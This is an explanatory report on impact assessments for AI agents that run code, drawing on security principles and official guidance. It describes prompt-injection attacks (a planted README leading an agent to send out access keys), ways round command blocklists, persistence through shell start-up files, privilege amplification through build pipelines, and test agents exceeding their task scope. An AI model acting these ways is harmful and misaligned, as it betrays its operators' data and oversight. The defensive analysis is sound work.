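# Risk-based impact assessment for code execution by AI agents

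## What code execution by an agent is, and what an impact assessment does

A risk-based impact assessment for code execution is a written review that an organisation carries out before it lets an AI agent run programs. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, such as repairing a piece of software or explaining a fall in sales. Code execution is the agent's ability to run programs or shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) that it has written or chosen. The assessment sets out who and what the agent could harm with that ability, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. "Risk-based" means that the effort put into the review depends on the danger, so an agent that can write to a payment system needs a longer review than one that draws charts from public figures.

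The review ends in either a refusal or a capability approval. A capability approval is a single decision, made before use, that the agent may run code within stated limits.

### How an agent comes to run a command

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The software around the model first combines the user's request and its own standing instructions into one text, the prompt, along with a list of available tools. A tool is a function or program the agent can call to act on something outside the model. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt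 and sends the longer prompt back. The model then chooses the next step based on the result. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into action. An organisation can put a check in that software. It needs one because a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, by Bolin's account, and the user may see few of them. The closing message does not fully record the work either, since the main product of a coding agent is often the files it has changed on the machine.

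### Suggested code, closed environments and live machines

People use the phrase "AI writes code" to describe three different arrangements. In the mildest, the model suggests code and a person decides whether to run it. Even if the person is careless, nothing happens until they act, so this is not code execution as defined above.

In a closed environment, the agent runs the code on a computer set aside for the purpose. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Code execution tool*, describes a container (an isolated part of a server) with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access. Code in the container can use only the files in its workspace and the libraries Anthropic installed beforehand. Each request gets a new container unless the developer asks to reuse an earlier one, which stays available for up to 30 days. A program that goes wrong there cannot delete a company's database,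 but it can spoil the files in the container or produce a wrong answer that does damage once somebody relies on it.

When an agent runs commands on a live machine, such as a working laptop or server, it has the permissions of the person who started it. Programmers call this ambient authority, meaning the permissions and credentials a program has because of where it runs and which user it runs as. The agent's code can therefore empty any shared folder that person can empty, and read a database password stored in any settings file they can open.

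Some products don't fit a single arrangement. Codex CLI runs on the user's machine but puts a boundary around its own shell tool. Bolin points out that this boundary doesn't cover tools the user connects from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. With Claude Code on the web, InfoQ (2025) reports, Anthropic copies the developer's code to a virtual machine that it manages, and the user's settings determine how much of the internet that machine can contact. An intermediary program checks that the agent sends changes only to the agreed branch of the project before attaching the real credential. Some developers give Claude both the closed container and a shell on their own systems, and Anthropic warns them that the model sometimes picks the wrong one or acts as if the two shared files. An assessor therefore has to ask where each tool runs code, rather than rely on the product's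 name.

In an invented example, a sales-analysis agent serves 200 finance staff. It writes and runs Python on a nightly copy of a database with 40,000 customer records, and it reads files that staff upload. The first proposal gives the agent a developer's service account (a login meant for programs) and open internet access.

### The sandbox and prompt injection

A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, networks and resources running code can use. To enforce it, the operating system or another program must block forbidden actions regardless of what the model writes. Codex, for example, includes in its prompt a description of the files and network access that the sandbox allows, which helps the model plan but does not enforce those limits. Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and a sandbox that permits it freely offers little protection against data theft.

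Prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The loop makes this possible because the text of every file or web page the agent opens goes into the same prompt as the user's request. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from a software security community, notes that the text can work even if people can't see it, so long as the model processes it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency doubts the problem will ever be completely solved, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Its official guidance is to judge the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access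 to the agent's tools, which for an agent with a shell includes running programs.

### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with the same model and sandbox can still differ considerably in how dangerous they are. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal.

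An agent's action space grows as its tools extend from sandboxes to the organisation's internal systems and then to outside services, and as it gains permission to write as well as read. Its autonomy depends partly on its instructions, which may set out a detailed procedure or let it use its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved, and IMDA distinguishes four levels. A human may approve every action; approve significant steps, such as writing to a database, while free to step in at any time; approve only critical steps, such as deleting the database; or only observe and perhaps audit the work afterwards. IMDA illustrates action space and autonomy with a software engineering agent.

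| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists folders, asks before reading a file, cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults, cannot write or contact outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and puts it into service on its own |

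The distinction matters because a safeguard may change one property without changing the other. Per-command approval, in which a person decides during use whether to allow each command, reduces the agent's autonomy but not its action space. The agent still has write permission when a reviewer approves requests without reading them. IMDA warns that constant approval leads to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. InfoQ reports that Anthropic makes a related case for its coding agent, presenting sandboxing as an answer to the limits of asking users about every shell command. A sandbox restricts the action space, so its protection doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

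In January 2026 IMDA defined an agent's action space as the actions it "is permitted to take". The May 2026 version changed this to the actions it "can take", though IMDA does not list the new wording among its main changes. The new wording is much better for code execution, because an agent may have permission only to analyse spreadsheets and yet be able, through a shell, to do whatever its account allows. IMDA also gives code execution as an example of a sandboxed tool that cannot affect any other system. That description fits Anthropic's closed container but not a shell on a developer's laptop. An assessor needs to know the agent's reach, which is everything its code can read, change, contact or cause to run, directly or through other systems.

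### What an impact assessment is

An impact assessment is a documented review, done before a system is used, of who and what the system could harm, how badly, and what its owners will do about it. The international reference is ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It gives voluntary guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and focuses on how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable uses the builder did not intend. ISO/IEC intends it to be used alongside its standards on AI management (42001), governance (38507) and risk management (23894).

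The American reference is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It is also voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and most of an impact assessment belongs under Map. Map has five parts: establishing the context in which people will use the system; categorising the system; understanding its capabilities, benefits and costs; mapping the risks of every component, including third-party software and data; and characterising the effects on people and organisations. After completing Map, the organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision. The framework is at version 1.0, and NIST is revising it.

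Neither text deals specifically with agents that run code. NIST gives classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples of systems. No heading in the ISO/IEC standard's contents list names tools, credentials or permissions, though an assessor could reasonably record them under the system's capabilities and deployment environment. Both texts supply a procedure, and whoever applies it to code execution has to add the technical questions.

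An impact assessment covers more than a security review, which examines how an attacker could get in and whether the defences would hold. An agent with flawless defences can still misread a request and overwrite a month of accounts, which harms the people who depend on them just as much as if an attacker had done it. An impact assessment also differs from model testing, which measures how a model behaves on chosen tasks under chosen conditions. A high score is weak evidence of what would happen if the model failed while it had an administrator's password.

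The three still belong together, in a sensible order. NIST places testing and security evaluation under Measure and ties them to the risks the organisation identified under Map, so the assessment determines what is worth testing. Information also flows back to the assessment. IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which security staff work out step by step how an attacker might proceed, as a source of concrete events to rate in the risk assessment.

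### The usual steps

Organisations use different forms but follow much the same sequence. The assessor begins by describing the system. The ISO/IEC standard has headings for the system's purpose, capabilities, data, models and deployment environment, the people it affects, and its intended and unintended uses. For an agent that runs code, this description records what the code can reach, and an error in it will carry through the rest of the assessment.

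Next the assessor identifies possible harms. ISO/IEC includes system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse alongside the harms and benefits of ordinary use. With code execution, it helps to name the failure mode behind each harm, meaning how the system goes wrong. The cause may be the agent itself, outside manipulation, or a broken tool or environment. A customer whose details end up on a public website suffers the same harm whatever the cause, but the remedies differ.

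The assessor then rates each harm, usually by how likely it is and how severe it would be. NIST suggests using evidence such as expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the development team. The first rating describes inherent risk, which is the risk before the organisation applies any safeguards. After the organisation chooses its safeguards, the assessor rates the harms again to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. Recording both ratings shows how much the organisation relies on its safeguards, and so how bad things would become if one of them failed.

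Someone with the authority to accept or refuse the residual risk must then do so. The decision is more meaningful if the organisation has already stated how much risk it will bear. NIST makes a documented risk tolerance part of Map, and ISO/IEC has organisations set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses when they build the assessment process. *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, advises companies to keep such records because a company without them may appear, in a regulatory investigation, to have considered the risks only after the incident.

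The last step is review. ISO/IEC recommends assessment throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, and NIST expects organisations to return to the Map function as context, capabilities and risks change. For an agent with shell access, even adding one credential to the machine where it runs can be such a change.

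## Why running code is treated differently from other tools

The case for reviewing code execution separately from an agent's other tools rests on five claims.

1. A reviewer can read the list of things a fixed tool does, while an interpreter (a program that runs whatever code it receives) has no such list.
2. No general procedure can tell from a program's text whether the program will behave safely.
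3. Code runs with ambient authority, so the permissions that matter are those of the running process.
4. Code can combine other tools or replace them, so a list of allowed tools stops limiting the agent.
5. Instructions hidden in a document can become a running program, which ordinary computer security counts among its gravest flaws.

All five are broadly true. Several need qualifying, though, and they don't add up to a rule that running code is always dangerous.

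### The same agent with and without an interpreter

A hypothetical support agent might have three tools. One reads a customer's ticket, one looks up rows in a single table of orders, and one sends mail only to the support team's inbox. A customer could still hide instructions in a ticket, and the agent might then mail the team a false summary that leads someone to refund the wrong order. But a reviewer can work out the possible damage from three short tool descriptions, and the agent can only cause that damage through mail that people read.

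Suppose a developer now adds a Python interpreter so the agent can draw charts of late deliveries. The interpreter runs on the same server as the other tools, under the same account, with no sandbox.

| | Three fixed tools | The same agent with unconfined Python |
|---|---|---|
| **Data it can read** | Tickets and one table | Any file or table the account can open |
| **Data it can change** | None, apart from adding mail to one inbox | Any file or table the account can write to |
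| **Where it can send data** | One mail address | Any machine the server can contact |
| **Programs it can start** | None | Any program on the server, and any it downloads |
| **After the task ends** | Nothing keeps running | A scheduled job or altered start-up file can run later |

The right-hand column follows from ordinary features of a server. The lookup tool needs a password to open the database, and it probably reads that password from a settings file. Python running under the same account can also read that file, connect to the database directly and read every table the password opens. It can then send the contents to any website, so the restriction to one mail address no longer protects the data. This requires no bug and no change to the three original tools, whose descriptions are still accurate.

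### What a reviewer can read

An order lookup tool runs code written in advance, which takes an order number and returns a row. A reviewer can read that code once and rely on the review until the code or its permissions change. A code interpreter's description ("runs Python") is accurate but gives the reviewer almost nothing to assess, because the input is a new program that the agent writes for each task.

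In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to start from no access and list what they allow, rather than start from full access and list what they forbid. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas nobody may notice a mistake in a list of prohibitions, which tends to let something through. The three-tool agent follows this advice, since it can do only what somebody provided for. An unconfined interpreter reverses the default, so the agent can do anything the account permits except what somebody thought to block.

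The distinction between fixed tools and interpreters is not always clear, however. A "database tool" that accepts any query in SQL, the standard database language, is also an interpreter. IMDA also describes agents whose main tool is a whole computer and browser, where they can take any action a person could take by clicking and typing, without specially defined tools. Code execution is the clearest example of an open-ended tool, but an assessor who looks only for the word "code" will miss others.

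### What Rice's theorem rules out

If nobody can list in advance what the agent's programs will do, an organisation could check each program just before it runs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that there is a mathematical limit on how well any such check can work.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Whether a program will ever delete a customer's record is one such property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can check.

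No checker can correctly identify, for every program, whether it deletes the file accounts.csv. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P that only performs a calculation, one could write a second program that runs P and then deletes accounts.csv. The second program deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any calculation finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

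This leaves a good deal open:

- **Cautious checkers.** A checker may refuse every program it cannot prove safe. It will turn away some harmless programs, which is often an acceptable price.
- **Particular programs.** A person can establish that a ten-line script adds up a column and does nothing else. The theorem excludes only a single method that succeeds on every program.
- **Restricted languages.** If a language has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, no program written purely in that language can do either, and nobody needs to analyse it to find out.
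- **Trial runs.** With a time limit of 60 seconds, an engineer can run the program on a disposable copy of the system and watch. The result holds for that input and may not hold for the next.
- **Limits on the environment.** A program cannot delete accounts.csv if the file isn't there.

The theorem applies equally to software written by people, which organisations run all day, so it does not prove that code execution can never be safe. However, developers test and repair one program over months before thousands of people use it, while an agent's program may be seconds old when it runs. Because predicting what each new program will do is unreliable, the theorem supports focusing on limits to what any program can do, which work even when a prediction is wrong.

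### Confinement

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) analysed the case of a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He treated confinement as a constraint that the surrounding system places on a program while it runs, not as a trait of the program. His case applies well to agents. The organisation is the customer, the agent's code is the untrusted program, and whoever planted a hidden instruction takes the owner's place.

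Total isolation, in which a program can call no other program, would be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well. For an agent, this means that a sandbox around the interpreter is effective only if everything the interpreter can call is also either trusted or confined.

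Lampson also listed ways for a program to leak data. It can write to a file that the program's owner later reads, but it can also encode information in the size of its bill, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can measure. He doubted that anybody could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel is impractical, he suggested limiting how much data it can carry. At a limit of two bits per second, a 12-character password would still leak in under a minute, but a 10-megabyte customer file would take more than a year.

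He observes that a program that leaks information usually leaves no sign of it, while one that does its job badly produces wrong output that people can notice. Assessors should account for this difference when they consider harm.

### Permissions that belong to the process

When a program tries to open a file, an ordinary operating system checks which account the program runs under, but not why the program is opening the file or whether that relates to the user's request. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, adds that a coding agent's processes often inherit passwords and access keys that the task doesn't require.

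In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) of Microsoft describes an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when the agent has more authority than the task requires and the excess spreads through the tools. A review that covers only the model and tools misses that excess.

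The standard remedy is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's proposal that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges needed for the job, chiefly to limit damage from accidents and errors. This is easy to apply to the order lookup, which needs to read only one table. It is harder with an interpreter, because nobody knows exactly what the job is until a user asks for something. Developers therefore have a reason to grant broad permissions in advance, and doing so may cause more harm than anything inherent in code.

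Excess permission can also make a harmless program dangerous without any change to its code. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

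Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and no way to keep them separate. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when staff added the permission. Tymshare first let programs choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to give the compiler a direct reference to each file that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. Programmers call such a reference a capability, a different sense of the word from that in "capability approval". With capabilities, the user could have passed the compiler only those files the user was entitled to change.

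Ambient authority also causes problems in fixed tools like the Tymshare compiler, but an interpreter makes them worse because it creates more opportunities for misuse. At Tymshare, the problem arose through one field where users typed a file name, whereas in an agent's Python, every line that accesses a file or a network can misuse the account's authority.

Goel describes a modern version, in which a company-wide assistant works under its own enterprise credentials. An employee who cannot open a certain code repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents, and so can anyone who steals that employee's login. Goel proposes access tokens that carry only the asking user's permissions. IMDA's official guidance includes a similar rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

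### When a list of tools stops limiting the agent

Fixed tools can also combine in harmful ways. An agent that reads a ticket and then sends mail might copy something from the ticket into the mail, though neither step looks wrong by itself. But with three tools, there are only six ways for the output of one to feed a different one, and a reviewer can check them all. An agent that can run code doesn't need the other tools. It can use Python to send mail or query a database directly, so the limits built into those tools apply only if the agent happens to use them.

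According to NVIDIA, attackers commonly get around restrictions on which commands an agent may run by reaching a forbidden tool through a permitted one. For example, a rule that blocks `curl`, a program for fetching web pages, does not stop a Python script from making the same web request. The software around the agent can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot monitor any further processes that the command launches. NVIDIA therefore recommends setting limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process regardless of how it started. It regards lists of permitted commands as a second line of defence at most.

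The same guidance shows that an agent without a tool for running code may still be able to run it by writing to certain files. On many machines, the terminal runs the contents of a settings file, `.zshrc`, whenever it opens. An agent that can write to that file can add a command that will run the next time the user opens a terminal. Some coding products also have "hooks", commands that run on certain events, often outside the sandbox.

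In Goel's build-pipeline scenario, a software team lets an agent start its build pipeline, the automated sequence that tests new code and releases it. The agent runs in a well-sealed container, but the pipeline runs elsewhere, with production passwords and permission to release software. The agent writes a script and starts the pipeline, which runs the script with privileges the container never had. The container works as intended but does not prevent this. Goel calls this privilege amplification. It also breaches Lampson's transitivity rule, since a confined program has called one that is neither confined nor safe to trust with its input.

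### From hidden text to a running program

In a remote code execution attack, an outsider gets someone else's computer to run a program of the outsider's choosing. Security engineers rank the flaws that allow this among the worst because the attacker can then do whatever the hijacked process can do. Developers of software built on language models can make this attack possible by passing model-written text to a function such as Python's `exec` or `eval`, which runs the text as code. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, lists this practice among the most serious and recurring problems in such software.

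Prompt injection lets an outsider influence that text. In Goel's coding-agent scenario, an attacker edits a README, the introductory file in a software project, to recommend running certain shell commands as part of the analysis. The agent reads the file and runs the commands, which inherit the access keys stored in the agent's environment and send them to the attacker's server. Ordinary remote code execution requires the attacker to find a defect in some program, but this attack succeeds even though Goel assumes that the machines and software all work as designed. The support agent is vulnerable to the same attack through a customer's ticket.

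The comparison with remote code execution needs a correction, because the severity of such a flaw depends on what the process can reach. The fifth claim therefore depends on the third. The usual assessment of these flaws assumes that nobody meant the machine to run a stranger's program and that nothing is in place to contain it. Web browsers run strangers' programs on almost every page they open, and people accept this because the browser keeps those programs away from the rest of the computer. Similarly, an attacker who gains control of code in an empty container, with no network and no passwords, gains very little.

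### An experiment with four of these risks

Goel also tested some of these risks on a small scale. The test agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had one tool each for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards and ten times with one, for a total of 80 runs, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended scope of its task.

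| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell when file tools would do | Shorter list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7, then 6 |
| Agent follows instructions planted in a project file | Filter on content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10, then 10 |
| Agent obtains secrets stored in its environment | Secrets removed | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10, then 10 |
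| Pipeline script sends secrets out | Script checked against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10, then 10 |

The content filter had to recognise malicious text, and half the runs still went wrong. It also added about 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept retrying to work around the missing content. Removing secrets from the environment didn't require judging any text. No run leaked them afterwards, the agent finished every task, and the extra running time was 23 seconds. This fits the view that limiting what a process can do is more reliable than predicting what it will do, although the two safeguards faced different scenarios, so the comparison isn't direct.

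The policy check on scripts shows that checking can be useful despite Rice's theorem. A check can catch a particular bad script every time, but it may miss a version that an attacker has rewritten to evade it.

The shell result shows that this agent sometimes used a more powerful tool than it needed, which is a reason to withhold the tool. It does not show that harm followed, because Goel's definition counts unnecessary use of the shell as unsafe in itself, and no secrets leaked in any of those runs. The number of runs is also small, and even zero unsafe runs in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in four. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration with a single model and synthetic scenarios, and does not use it to estimate how often such failures happen in real deployments.

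### When running code is the safer choice

A good objection to singling out code execution is that a tool with few possible actions is easy to review but not necessarily safe. Suppose a tool can only pay a given sum to a given bank account. A reviewer can read its whole list of actions in a few seconds, but an agent that calls it once with the wrong account number may lose the money for good. Compare an interpreter in a sealed container that holds public sales figures and has no network connection or passwords. It can run countless programs, but the worst of them can only damage files that nobody needs.

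IMDA's framework supports this objection. It separates sandboxed tools from those that reach other systems, and it rates an agent's impact by factors such as access to sensitive data, the ability to write as well as read, and whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Running code is not one of the listed factors. Yet the framework's January 2026 version also names code execution as an example of a high-risk task, for which organisations should consider a self-contained environment with limited access to networks and data. The two passages are consistent if "high-risk" refers to inherent risk and the sandbox-only category describes the risk that remains once the containment is in place.

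Refusing to let an agent run code also has drawbacks. An agent that totals 10,000 invoices without a program has to generate the total as text, and it may be wrong in a way that nobody can trace. If the agent writes a short program instead, a colleague can read the calculation and run it again. The sales-analysis agent could easily be safer with a well-confined interpreter than without one.

The objection is weak because it assumes the code is sealed off. NVIDIA warns that many common sandboxes share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. Some products confine only the shell and leave other tools outside the sandbox. Even a perfect container has to return its results. If the agent also has an ordinary mail tool, it can compile a list of customers in a sealed interpreter and then email the list to an outsider. An assessor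 therefore has to judge how well the agent as a whole is sealed off.

The five claims support assessing reach separately whenever an agent can run code, because an assessor cannot determine reach from the tool's description. They give no reason to presume that every use of code execution is high risk. Assessing reach might take a paragraph for the container of public sales figures, while the same organisation could sensibly spend weeks on the payment tool.

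## What sets off a separate assessment

Organisations cannot give every new piece of software a full assessment, so they need triggers, which are conditions that send a proposed system to a fuller review. Triggers by use depend on what the system is for, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. Triggers by data depend on the information it handles, such as health records. Triggers by capability depend on what the system can do, such as run code, whatever its purpose.

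No law or published policy appears to require an impact assessment simply because an agent can run code. Most rules that apply to agents depend on what the agent is used for or what data it handles, and both kinds of trigger can miss an agent that could do serious harm through the systems it can reach.

### What triggers by use and by data miss

Triggering an assessment based on a system's use works well for decisions about people. A hiring system can treat thousands of applicants unfairly even if it only produces a score, and its purpose is known from the start. But an agent with a routine purpose may still have extensive permissions. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe such a case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their scenario, an organisation gives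 a patching agent write access to files across the whole system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The organisation loses records it would need to investigate an intrusion. A trigger based on use would not have sent this agent to review, because patching computers does not belong on a list with hiring and lending.

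Using the type of data as a trigger is also well established. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes health records on a large scale. But an agent's code can cause harm even when the data isn't sensitive. If a researcher asks an agent to analyse public weather measurements on a university's shared supercomputer, a mistake in the agent's code could start 10,000 jobs and delay everyone else's work, or empty a folder that several research groups share. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a policy for its high-performance computing systems, gives such risks as reasons for restricting agents.

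Triggers based on data can also miss data that the agent is able to open but isn't meant to use. On the form, the researcher states what data the agent will use, and may honestly write "weather measurements". But an agent with a shell under the researcher's account can also open any other folder the account can open, perhaps including patient records from an earlier project. Whether the trigger applies depends on what the agent can access, and nobody has worked that out because the agent has not yet gone to review.

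Asking whether the agent can run code avoids this circularity. Reach is a better measure of danger, but it takes work to establish, whereas the person proposing an agent can usually say on the first day whether it runs code. If it does, somebody needs to look into its reach.

A trigger based on whether an agent can run code will often apply, because many agent products now include a code interpreter. Some of these interpreters are isolated so well that there is little to review. This trigger also misses a hiring system that only produces a score. An organisation therefore needs all three kinds of trigger. Any one of them should be enough to start a review, and the risk should determine how long the review takes.

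### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider (roughly, the organisation that develops it or has it developed) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Running code is not a listed purpose, so an agent that analyses sales figures is not high-risk even if it has access to a shell.

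The Act also has a rule on later changes. A "substantial modification" is a change, made after a system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new conformity assessment. How this applies to an agent that gains code execution depends on what the agent was for:

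- **A sales-analysis agent gains a shell, and its purpose stays the same.** The agent was never high-risk, so there is no conformity assessment to repeat. The rule does not apply, however much the shell adds to the agent's reach.
- **A hiring agent gains a Python interpreter.** The rule probably applies if the provider had not planned for the interpreter, because the requirements for high-risk systems include robustness and cybersecurity. If the provider had planned for it, the original assessment should already have covered it.
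- **A company turns its sales-analysis agent into a tool for ranking job applicants.** The company takes on a provider's duties because it has changed the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It would do so even if the agent could not run code.

The last case can easily happen unofficially when an agent can execute code. An employee can upload a folder of CVs to a sales-analysis agent and ask it to rank the candidates, and the interpreter can process CVs as easily as invoices. It is less clear whether one employee doing this counts as the company changing the system's purpose. Whatever the legal answer, an assessor should ask what else staff could do with the interpreter.

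Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and firms that score people's credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. This duty again depends on what the system is used for. The Act does include a model's autonomy and access to tools among the criteria the European Commission uses to decide whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". But the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not on a company that gives an agent built on the model a shell and a password.

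### Guidance from the six agencies and from Singapore

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies is official but not binding. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, since abolishing a low-value process may be less risky than automating it with an agent.

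For agents that run code, the advice on access is more useful than the advice on tasks. In the agencies' own scenario, the harm came from write access to the whole file system, even though the task, installing patches, sounds low-risk because it is repetitive and well defined. The agencies recommend mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. For an agent with a shell, those mechanisms have to be the sandbox and the account's permissions, not the tool list.

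The agencies also recommend deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing at each phase. Continuous evaluation should inform decisions to expand or reduce an agent's access, and these decisions are natural points for an organisation to reopen an assessment. The agencies mention code execution by name only in advice to developers and vendors about testing, where they recommend evaluating a system under changes in its model, its tools and its access to resources such as web search or code execution. It follows that tests of an agent without a shell are weak evidence of how the same agent would behave with one. The agencies do not tell organisations that use agents to hold a separate review when they give an agent a shell.

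IMDA describes a phased deployment at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. GovTech introduced two coding assistants in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first it allowed only its own employees to use them, only on non-critical systems that held less data, and without connections to outside tool servers. The assistants could already plan and carry out tasks in a developer's own environment, so GovTech was phasing in users, connections and systems. In the second phase it is extending access to developers in other agencies, then to contractors, and adding approved tool servers a few at a time. An organisation that reviewed only the introduction of code execution would have done one review, in October 2025, and missed the later expansions.

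Singapore's framework is also official guidance, and it is voluntary. In version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, IMDA lists factors that affect the risk of using an agent.

| Factors that affect how severe the harm would be | Factors that affect how likely it is |
|---|---|
| How much error the field can tolerate | How far the agent sets its own course |
| Access to sensitive data | How complex the task is |
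| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Range of actions, and whether the agent can write as well as read | Whether an outside party supplies or operates the agent |
| Whether anyone can reverse its actions | How complex the whole system is, for example with several agents |

External systems appear in both columns because an agent can leak data to them and pick up prompt injections from them.

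Adding a shell can change several of these factors at once, and anybody who rated the agent again would notice. But IMDA sets no scores and no threshold for a full assessment, and a list of factors alone does not prompt anybody to repeat the rating. That prompt comes from the framework's guidance on managing change, where IMDA includes "tool modifications" among the events that should start a change review. Giving an agent an interpreter fits that description. This is the closest that either piece of official guidance comes to making code execution a trigger.

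### NIST's overlays for agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting and adjusting controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project will produce overlays for AI. Two of its five proposed use cases concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

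NIST had not drafted either agent overlay by 20 October 2026, when it last updated the project's page. It had posted a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. Until October the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles, so a search for the overlays needs to cover both names.

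The finished overlays may not settle when an organisation should carry out an assessment, because an overlay helps it choose controls for a system it has already decided to secure. NIST also proposes to divide the overlays by number of agents, so an agent that draws charts in a sealed container could start from the same overlay as one that can run shell commands as an administrator.

NIST has moved faster on identity, meaning how an agent proves what it is and whom it acts for. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published ten design tenets on 27 October, including minimal, temporary and revocable access. Organisations are to apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data, tools and skills it can use. An agent's ability to run code should therefore affect how strictly an organisation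 applies the tenets. They are an early blueprint, and NIST acknowledges that current technology cannot fully meet all of them.

### Rules that organisations set for themselves

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* pairs a data-based trigger with questions about capability. Stanford describes the framework as "not a policy or a mandate", but warns that people who certify their systems inaccurately are subject to its disciplinary standards.

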